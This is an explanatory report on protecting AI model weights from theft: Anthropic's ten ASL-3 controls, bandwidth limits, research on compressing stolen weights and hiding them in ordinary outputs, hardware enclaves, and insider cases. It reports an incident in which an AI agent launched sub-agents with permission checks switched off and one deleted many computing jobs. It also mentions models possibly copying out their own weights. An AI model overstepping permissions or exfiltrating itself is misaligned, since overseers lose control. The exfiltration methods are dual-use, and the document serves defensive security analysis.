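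Finally, the weights go to the machines that answer users. These hold a complete, usable copy in memory and need some connection to the outside world. Once a model is public, copies also spread to other companies' data centres. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists four ways to reach Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time: directly from Anthropic, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A model that only staff use doesn't need all those copies, but the developer has to send them out before a launch.

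Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company implemented its ASL-3 standard. Outside partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including approval before anyone deploys a model, protection against insiders, and logs that auditors can check. Anthropic still depends on other companies' staff, buildings and hardware.

Anthropic also sorted attacks into six routes: taking over an employee's device, tampering with something a supplier provides, breaking into an office or coercing someone, attacking cloud systems, privilege escalation (turning limited access into wider access), and exfiltration itself. Employees' laptops matter even if they never hold any weights, because they hold the logins to other systems.

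### The ten controls

Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet ASL-3 in 2025. Its February 2026 report describes ten of them, and the August report lists the same ten, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Several controls make a stolen login less useful. An engineer might type a password into an attacker's fake login page. Hardware security keys protect against this because each key works only with the genuine site's address. If the attacker obtains a valid login some other way, device authorisation rejects it unless it comes from a laptop that Anthropic manages and has approved. Network source rules also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a stolen access token shouldn't work from the attacker's own servers.

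All three controls are much weaker if the attacker takes over the engineer's approved laptop. Software allowlisting is meant to prevent that by letting only pre-approved programs run on employees' devices. In 2025 Anthropic described it, together with its threat detection software, as blocking "less sophisticated malware". A more sophisticated attacker may still exploit a flaw in an approved program, or get malicious code into an update that the company then approves.

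Hourly re-authentication limits how long an intruder can use a privileged cloud account before someone has to log in again. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to log in. Shorter sessions still help if other controls slow copying, because an intruder may not be able to copy much of the weights in an hour.

Two-person approval is the most direct protection for the weights. An employee who wants access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically, so one hijacked account is not enough to get access. But the approver may be careless or involved in the theft, and the machines that serve the model presumably load its weights without a person asking each time.

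Someone who approves dozens of legitimate requests for weights could become careless. In a separate part of the February report, Anthropic described a similar problem among employees who review commands before its coding assistant runs them. It found that their review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people had stopped being careful.

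Cloud storage restrictions stop anyone from copying weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, such as another cloud account. Network segmentation separates sensitive systems from less sensitive ones, so that a break-in at the company's website doesn't give direct access to the checkpoints. Both controls depend on correct settings, and an administrator who can change those settings can disable either one. Segmentation also has to leave some connections open, since the weights must move from training to storage and from storage to the serving machines.

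Central monitoring collects logs from across the company and automatically searches them for unusual patterns. It can catch an attacker who has passed every other control, but only if the logs include the relevant activity and someone reacts in time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which the company was not logging an employee's AI use. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Quietly copying a file would have left a less obvious trace, though network logs might still have caught a large transfer.

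Unlike the rest, Anthropic's tenth control, a limit on outbound bandwidth, is meant to slow theft even if an intruder has already reached the weights.

The same controls also have to work against Anthropic's own models, which might try to copy their own weights out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the "blocking interventions" in its chapter on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

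### What Anthropic excludes and redacts

The ten controls, like the ASL-3 standard they serve, are not meant to stop states that target the company or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. In February Anthropic said that defending against these attackers requires more investment in security than it has made so far.

In August the company went further, saying that no frontier developer can defend against those attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also relays three reasons why theft is becoming harder to prevent. Developers are adding computing power from many providers, some with less mature security than others. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than companies' defences, partly because of AI. As developers make it harder to exploit a model in other ways, such as through distillation or anonymous accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more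 attractive.

Readers cannot easily judge how completely the ten controls are in place. In February Anthropic removed some text about two-person approval for public safety reasons. In August it withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. This is reasonable, because a published list of gaps would help attackers, but readers cannot tell whether a caveat concerns a trivial exception or a large share of the company's systems. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so at least some existed then.

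Outside assessments don't settle the question either. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the account of two people who told the Financial Times that both companies are at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That lack of access seriously weakens a judgement about whether a company has reached SL3. It matters less for SL4, because Anthropic itself excludes the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

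In a 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI explained that more than one person must approve access to its stored research weights, and that machines in its research environment can send data only to an approved list of internet addresses. Such a list complements a bandwidth limit by blocking direct uploads to an attacker's server, but it doesn't block uploads to an approved site where the attacker also has an account. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promises encrypted weights, several layers of security and, for its most capable models, access limited mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Google DeepMind, in its 2025 framework, recommends RAND's levels instead of listing particular controls.

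### How a bandwidth limit works

Limiting how much data can leave secure systems each day makes model weights slow to steal, because they are unusually large for a valuable secret. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", meaning several trillion bytes, whereas a password or a chemical formula is small enough to send in a fraction of a second. The longer the theft takes, the more time defenders have to notice it.

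Suppose the weights take up two trillion bytes and the developer lets at most 100 billion bytes leave each day. A thief would need 20 days to copy them out, even if no other data left. If the defenders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the thief first compresses the weights to a tenth of their size, the theft takes two days and succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The developer would have to cut the limit to 10 billion bytes a day to make the theft take 20 days again.

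The limit also makes other controls more useful. At 100 billion bytes a day, an intruder whose session ends after an hour can copy out about four billion bytes, or 0.2 per cent of the uncompressed weights, and would need about 480 such sessions to copy them all.

In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other measures. It expected eventually to make them low enough that even a thief who had broken into most of its systems would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before being noticed. The work had already helped the company detect attacks, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could set a limit.

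### Compressing the weights first

How much protection a limit gives therefore depends on how small a thief can make the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies this question. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and answer quickly. A thief has neither constraint and can accept a badly damaged copy, as long as further training can repair it for much less than the cost of training a new model.

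The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and sorted similar groups into clusters. They stored only each group's cluster number and a codebook of typical values for each cluster. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After decompressing the weights, they briefly trained the model to restore its abilities.

The tests used two small public models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The originals use 16 bits per weight. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. It compares the new method with AQLM, a leading compression method for models in everyday use.

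| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score, new method | Score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| 7 billion | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| 7 billion | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
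| 7 billion | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At roughly one bit per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points, while the AQLM version did no better than guessing. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 per cent of what the model's developers had trained it on. When the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights, it still did no better than guessing, so the compressed weights must have kept the knowledge.

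The larger model held up much worse. It lost nine points at sevenfold compression and 22 at elevenfold, and at the two milder settings the new method did no better than AQLM or only slightly better. One likely reason is that the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model. A serious thief would use more. Still, the researchers go well beyond these tests when they summarize their results as 16-fold to 100-fold compression with "minimal trade-offs". Even the smaller model had some damage that the test score doesn't reflect, since at 1.15 bits per weight it had become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

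The case for 100-fold compression relies on a different measurement. Brown and colleagues found that larger models tend to be easier to compress, and that they could shrink Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model, 160-fold while keeping the weights close to their original values. But they did not fully test what the compressed model could do. Small errors in the weights don't guarantee small errors in the answers, so the result is a reason for concern but doesn't show that a model compressed this much would still work well.

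The reduction also depends on how compressed the weights already are. Companies often serve models compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight, and going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks the files by a factor of only about 3.5. A developer that bases its bandwidth limit on the size of the files on its servers should allow for some further compression, but perhaps not for a factor of 16.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

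Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take. Their imagined attacker has already broken into a machine that serves a public model and can read its unencrypted weights. The defenders inspect outgoing data, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in normal answers to fake accounts. Choosing between two synonyms, for example, can carry one bit. In the researchers' formula, the time in days is

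T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. With a chance p of discovery each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each (3.6 trillion bytes), 200,000 fake accounts, a hidden share of one tenth and 32-fold compression. These assumptions give the following times.

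| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters more than compression. A service that produces video has to send out so much data that someone could copy out even an uncompressed model within hours. The researchers therefore suggest keeping the language model on physically separate machines from those that produce images, voice and video, so that its machines have to send out little more than text.

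The chances of success depend heavily on the assumed daily chance of discovery, which is close to a guess. The researchers set it at 0.1 per cent. At that rate, compression raises the thief's chance of success for the text-only service from 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If the daily chance of discovery were 1 per cent, the thief's chance of success would be about 15 per cent even with compression. The researchers also ignored the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to notice, and that compressing trillions of weights on a hacked server might attract attention.

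An unreleased model is much easier to protect by limiting outgoing data. Under the researchers' assumptions, a text service with 100 million users sends out about three trillion bytes a day, so a limit on the whole service couldn't be much lower than that. This is nearly the size of the model, which is 3.6 trillion bytes. If only a company's 5,000 employees used the model, and each received a hundred times as much text as the average user, they would need only 15 billion bytes a day. Even a thief who could use that entire allowance would take 240 days to send out the model, or 24 days if it were compressed tenfold.

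### Three changes to the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. The first makes them harder to compress. Compression relies on patterns, so the researchers trained a small model with a penalty for correlations between the rows of its weight tables, which made the numbers look more random. The effect was noisy, and the compressed model became only 3 to 10 per cent larger, so a theft that would have taken 20 days would take 22 at most.

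The second defence is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. Some parts of a model depend only on the product of two weight tables, so a developer can multiply one table by a matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse, and the two changes cancel out. A thief who copies the weights slowly would end up with tables from different versions, and the stolen model would not work. Similarly, 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both equal 24, but a 6 taken from the first pair and a 2 taken from the second give only 12.

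The thief can undo much of this with singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical procedure that converts different versions of a pair into a common form. The researchers recovered useful weights for one layer after a few dozen steps of training. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder. The defence might therefore delay a thief, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

The third defence is a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made each copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the researchers could still read the whole record after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They considered this the most promising of the three defences because it takes little compute and is robust.

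A watermark does not stop anyone from taking the weights, but it helps a developer trace a leak after finding the stolen model. It is therefore useful if a criminal publishes the model, but of little use if an intelligence agency keeps it on its own computers. The researchers did not test the watermark against deliberate attempts to remove it. Strong compression might also damage it, because the watermark is a faint pattern in the kind of fine detail that compression discards.

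### Protection inside the chip

Brown and colleagues left hardware security out of their calculations and assumed that the attacker already has access to unencrypted weights in a server's memory. Hardware protection is meant to make that access harder to get. Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while a model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls its operating system can then normally read them.

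Confidential computing closes much of this gap by using a secure enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system or works for the cloud provider. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key server holds the key. The server releases the key only after the chip proves what software it is running. To do this, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint does not match and the weights stay encrypted.

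Nvidia has offered this for AI chips since its H100 generation. A simpler measure is secure boot, which checks that a chip starts only with authorised firmware. As Brown and colleagues note, some Nvidia chips have it, but not every server uses it.

An enclave does not help if the approved software has a flaw that lets a user extract the weights, because that software has to be able to read them. It also does not help if an insider can add a malicious program to the approved list, so the list needs its own two-person approval. Someone with physical access to the hardware, such as a data centre technician, could also defeat the enclave. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated one such attack, called TEE.fail, which can't be carried out over the internet. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the connection between processor and memory and extract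 the secrets used to verify the identity of Intel and AMD chips. They could then also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

### What SL4 and SL5 would add

At the higher levels, defenders replace software settings with physical limits. An intruder with administrator rights can raise a bandwidth limit set in software. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit. One way is to connect the secure area to the outside through a slow link. A link of 10 million bits per second can carry at most 108 billion bytes a day, whatever an attacker does to the software, so copying out the weights in the earlier example would take more than 18 days. Because compression could cut that to two days, a careful developer might choose a link ten times slower.

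Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on a completely isolated network, as SL5 requires, and that it saw its bandwidth limits as preparation. Training suits isolation fairly well because a cluster needs to receive a lot of data but send out little. Engineers can install a data diode, a link with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that signals physically cannot travel back.

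A developer can't serve the public from a fully isolated facility, because it would need at least one narrow opening to send out the model's text. SL5 is therefore much more realistic for a model used only inside the company.

Even when computers are isolated from networks, people can carry data in or out on portable drives. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached isolated computers on USB drives around 2009. A drive the size of a stick of chewing gum can hold two trillion bytes, and bandwidth limits don't stop someone from carrying it out. An offline site therefore needs searches, guards, controls on every device that enters, and supervision of everyone who works there.

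Suppliers become more important too, because an attacker who cannot reach the network may tamper with equipment before it arrives. At ASL-3, Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors, scans the outside software it depends on and uses digital signatures to check that nobody has altered its programs. These steps help against a tampered software library, but much less against a chip, network card or power controller that a state has modified in the factory. Making such parts in-house, one of the options at SL5, is hard, since even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on other companies to manufacture them.

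In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz sees only marginal progress on Anthropic's promised research into stopping the best-resourced attackers and on its related goals. He also points out that excellent security would prevent theft and perhaps some internal misuse, but not most of the other dangers of AI that automates research.

### The cost to research

There is little evidence on how much these controls slow research. In 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range the company had expected to need, but that figure measures staffing rather than delay. On delay, Anthropic wrote only that its stricter reviews of code changes and related measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed. This was partly because its own model, Claude, helped review routine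 changes, so the time saved depends on how well Claude spots malicious code.

Most of the ten controls probably take little of researchers' time. Touching a security key takes seconds, and so does logging in again every hour. Two-person approval takes longer, and the total delay depends on how often people need raw access. A researcher who makes four requests a day and waits 15 minutes for each would lose an hour. But many researchers only need to ask the model questions or start a standard training job, and a developer can let them do both without giving them the weight files.

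Bandwidth limits are harder on people who study how models work internally, including safety researchers. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number, recording all of them takes two million bytes per token. At that rate, 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, would use up an allowance of 100 billion bytes. Researchers can avoid this by analysing the data inside the secure area and sending out only the results. That works if the area has enough computing power and good tools, which the company has to build in advance.

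Full isolation would be far more disruptive. Researchers could not download a new software library when they needed it, work from home or use an AI assistant that runs elsewhere. Someone would have to inspect every update before it entered the facility, and a fault that a supplier could normally fix remotely might stop work for days. A developer could reduce the burden by keeping copies of its tools and AI assistants inside and isolating only its most dangerous models. Sharing a model between several clouds would also become difficult, because it requires large transfers that look much like theft and need an exception to the limits.

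## How do developers guard against insiders?

Hardware security keys, approved laptops and network rules mainly keep out people who pretend to be employees. An insider may already have the login, approved device and knowledge of where the weights are that an outsider would have to obtain, and often knows which actions would set off an alarm. Bandwidth limits and two-person approval still hinder insiders, but the company also has to decide what access to give each employee and detect when someone misuses it.

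*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists personal grievances, misguided ideology and espionage for a foreign state among the reasons staff might turn on a developer. It also points out that unreleased models make a malicious insider more dangerous, because the models are worth stealing and because an insider can do harm with them without stealing anything. For example, companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, so that testers can measure what a model can do. Someone with access to one of these could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

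### The steps of an insider threat programme

The companies promised the White House a programme to *detect* insider threats, but detection works badly without several other steps around it.

A company can first vet candidates for sensitive roles by checking their identity, work history and criminal record, and asking about conflicts of interest such as a stake in a rival. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class vetting cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are difficult to catch. Vetting at hiring also cannot detect later changes in an employee's situation. An honest employee may run into debt, fall out with a manager or get an offer from a competitor.

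The company then gives people access according to their roles. Many employees only need to ask a model questions, some need to train it further, and few need to read the weight files. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people with each level of access. Developers would include anyone who can reach the weights of retired models, which may still be highly capable, and would separately count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

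Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a dangerous task alone. One form is two-person approval. Another is to deny the people who administer the weight servers access to those servers' logs, so that a thief among them can't erase the evidence. Senior managers are harder to guard against because they can pressure or replace the person whose approval they need. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted.

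Logs record who opened, copied or changed what, and they are mainly useful for reconstructing what happened after an incident. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic believed that an AI agent that deleted computing jobs on its cluster had made a mistake, but could not confirm this because it had no record to check.

Software detects unusual behaviour by comparing each person's activity with their own past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. It might flag an engineer who downloads files from a project they have never worked on, or who logs in from one country while their badge opens a door in another. Most flags will be false alarms. Suppose a company watches 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and each month the software flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest people. It will flag about 20 honest employees a month, so only about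 one flag in 23 will point to the thief. If the company watches only the 50 people who can reach the weights, and the thief is among them, about two flags in three will be right. Limiting access therefore makes detection much more useful and reduces the number of possible thieves.

A flag should lead to an investigation by a small group, usually from the security, legal and personnel departments. The group has to preserve the evidence before confronting anyone, and decide whether to suspend access during the investigation. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report how many people they flagged in each period, as far as employment and privacy law allows. They also want developers to report staff violations of security rules, whether or not anyone established malicious intent.

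The last step is to remove access when someone leaves. The company has to close accounts, cancel access tokens, collect devices and change any shared passwords. It should also review what the person copied in the preceding months, since people who plan to take material tend to do so before they announce they are leaving. This is harder with contractors, because the developer may not learn that someone has left unless the contractor's employer reports it.

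### What developers have confirmed

Anthropic has publicly confirmed several of these steps. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, the company describes two-party controls on its models, a separate check that each user is authorised to access them, and multifactor authentication. Suppliers that hold its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and have recognised certifications. Anthropic's central monitoring includes logging and at least some detection. OpenAI's approval rule for research weights is a form of separation of duties, and Microsoft's promise about core teams amounts to role-based access.

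Anthropic's overview and its list of ten weight-security controls give much less detail about personnel measures. Neither describes background checks on Anthropic's staff, how the company investigates them or what it does when they leave, though it may well have procedures for all three. Delaney and colleagues recommend submitting such details to regulators in confidence, so that a malicious insider can't learn what to avoid. But a developer could publish roughly how many people can access the weights, which would help outsiders judge the risk without helping a thief much.

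A developer may know little about people it counts as trusted. Some of the best public evidence on vetting concerns workers who could only talk to the models, not access the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people working for outside vendors used Anthropic's human feedback platforms to rate its models' answers or converse with them for training. Anthropic left the vetting of these workers to the vendors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off on those platforms. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of would-be weapon makers it plans for, and that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of them. It reviewed the conversations and found no clearly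 concerning misuse.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a software engineer and Chinese national, in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents dealt with Google's AI chips and the large computing systems built from them, and none of the reports mentions model weights.

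While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, and in November 2023 he pitched for investment on stage in Beijing, The Wire China (2026) reported. Prosecutors argued that he planned to replicate and improve Google's computing platform. They also cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

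On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts but found that the evidence supported the theft verdicts. The espionage charge requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, and according to Business Today (2026) the judge found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended this during the relevant period.

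On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge also imposed a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. Each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years. A sentence of less than a year is unlikely to deter someone who hopes to build a valuable company from what they take.

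Ding's theft from Google lasted almost a year, and a bandwidth limit meant to protect weights would not have caught it. Even at a million bytes per page, 2,000 pages come to two billion bytes, a thousandth the size of a two-trillion-byte model. According to the original 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A system that looks for the company's own files leaving the network could easily miss them. A rule that work laptops may connect only to company cloud accounts would have been more likely to work, though enforcing it requires distinguishing a personal Google account from a corporate one at the same provider.

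Ding's behaviour gave other signs. The indictment alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was working there while he was in China. Comparing badge records with the locations of his logins might have exposed this. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after he resigned and it learned of his pitch in Beijing. If the investigator had searched his older activity immediately, Google would probably have found them some weeks sooner, but still long after he took the material.

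### xAI and its former engineer

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued former engineer Xuechen Li. The company alleged that Li had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to take to a new job at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. It asked the court to make Li hand over personal devices for examination and to bar him from working at OpenAI until he had deleted the material, PPC Land reported. These are one party's allegations in a civil case, so they are much weaker evidence than the jury's findings about Ding.

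A month later xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed an amended version on 15 June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she ruled xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. xAI had pointed to questions about Li's past projects during hiring. Lin considered such questions routine and warned that ruling otherwise might expose an employer to liability whenever it asked about a candidate's previous work. She did not decide what Li himself took.

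The reported allegations concern source code and other confidential information, not weights. They also show why the weeks before a departure matter, since monitoring software may not flag an engineer for copying material they use every day until they resign. Reviewing recent downloads before the engineer's last working day is the control most likely to catch this. It can't stop the engineer from leaving with what they remember, and a new employer will legally benefit from some of that knowledge.

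### Who got into Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and offered it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later journalists reported that people outside those organisations had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), they belonged to a private online forum and had used it regularly.

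One of the unauthorized users of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model worked for a contractor to the company, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group combined that person's login with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up, and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they found the model by guessing its web address. Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected, Tech Brew (2026) reported.

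In its August risk report, Anthropic gave a fuller account of an incident. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software use a model. They then used models for purposes other than their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody took weights or reached customer data.

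These accounts probably describe the same event, although Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this. Both are set in April 2026 and involve Mythos Preview, a contractor and access through a vendor's environment. The dates also fit, since Bloomberg's report on 21 April came exactly two weeks after the announcement on 7 April. The outside tip could also have been a journalist's enquiry.

The two accounts differ on the method and the people. The press described a borrowed login, a guessed address and a group of forum members, while Anthropic described a software flaw, an API key and several contractors. A single intrusion could involve all of these, for example if a contractor obtained the key and shared it with friends. It is possible but less likely that there were two events, because outsiders would have had to reach the same restricted model through vendors twice within weeks, and Anthropic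 would have had to leave the one that made headlines out of its fuller account.

Either way, the intruders never had the weights. They could only send questions to the model, and Anthropic could cut them off. The breach therefore didn't violate the 2023 pledge to protect weights, but it did let people who weren't on the access list use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect their internal models, calls the breach perhaps the most significant of several lapses at Anthropic that spring. The others were accidents. In March a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early, and someone mistakenly published the source code of Anthropic's coding tool.

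Restricting access more tightly by role would have been the best protection against the contractors. Their key was issued for data labelling, which did not require access to the company's most restricted model. Rejecting the key outside approved networks would also have helped, unless the group was working through the vendor's own environment. Monitoring should have caught the unusual use but apparently missed it for about two weeks, and the 90-minute response began only when someone outside the company spoke up.

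### Are a cloud partner's staff insiders?

Developers can revoke contractors' access, but the companies that run the data centres are harder to exclude, because Anthropic must put the weights on their machines to serve its models there. In a public exchange with an Anthropic employee, one critic argued that Anthropic therefore fell short of its own ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop corporate spies. But Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in developing models, and some of their managers and technicians control buildings and machines that hold its weights. If the standard covers these people, Anthropic has to be able to stop them, and the critic thought it probably couldn't. If the standard exempts them as "sophisticated insiders", the exemption could extend to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which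 few readers of the policy would expect.

The employee replied that the standard does cover partner staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorisation to access the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against these staff and was meeting the standard in letter and broadly in spirit. However, the employee was not responsible for that judgement and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. The employee also disputed that an exempt person could take the weights with impunity, saying Anthropic would still treat the theft as a security incident, even if it had never claimed it could prevent it.

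The critic accepted the second point, that someone may have permission to use the weights without having permission to move them to another machine or work on them unlogged. The two did not agree on the first point. The critic still believed that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both a motive and an opportunity to get at the weights, and that Anthropic's standard excluded many of them in a way outsiders would not expect.

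Anthropic's wording supports the critic more than the employee. Its February 2026 risk report defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access to the systems, not permission to read the weights, so a technician who repairs the servers meets it in the ordinary sense of "lasting access." On that reading, Anthropic exempts the people its employee considered covered. If "access" means only a login, the technician is covered, and Anthropic needs physical protection in other companies' buildings that can stop a skilled person with tools and plenty of time.

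This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its standard. The company requires its hosting partners to guard against insiders too, and outsiders don't know what a partner's technician could do. But the critic showed that the standard's wording can commit Anthropic to much less than it seems to. Anthropic could fix the wording by listing the kinds of partner staff it considers exempt, which would reveal almost nothing about its defences.

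### Surveillance, hiring and dissent

Stricter controls on insiders mostly affect honest people. A company can monitor its systems, recording who opened a checkpoint and where it went, or monitor its staff, reading their messages and tracking their movements. Monitoring systems is more directly tied to theft and easier to justify to employees. Monitoring staff might reveal a plan before anyone acts on it, as a search of public records might have revealed Ding's company, but it also produces many more false suspicions. People who feel watched may also move their conversations to private phones, which the company can't monitor.

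*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should survey their staff before tightening security, to learn how new rules would affect what they work on and where. It also suggests counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working for teams under heavy pressure. There is no direct evidence that these measures prevent theft, but they could plausibly reduce the number of people with a grievance, though they would do little about a professional spy. Staff cooperation also helps with detection, because colleagues may notice things that software does not. Delaney and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise manipulation and giving them a confidential way to report that someone is targeting them.

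Hiring raises the most sensitive questions. AI companies recruit from a small international pool, and if they rejected people because of their nationality, they would lose many good researchers and could break American discrimination law. They would also miss much of the danger, since the alleged beneficiary in the xAI case was an American competitor and the Mythos users seem to have been mostly curious. Deeper checks on the few people who can access the weights, whatever their nationality, would be fairer and probably more effective. Developers also have to apply similar limits and monitoring to AI agents, which can misuse internal access much as employees can.

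Developers can use the logs that identify a thief to identify a whistleblower as well. Anthropic gives its employees three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety policy. The third channel is anonymous only if the security team is unable, or at least forbidden, to look up who used it.

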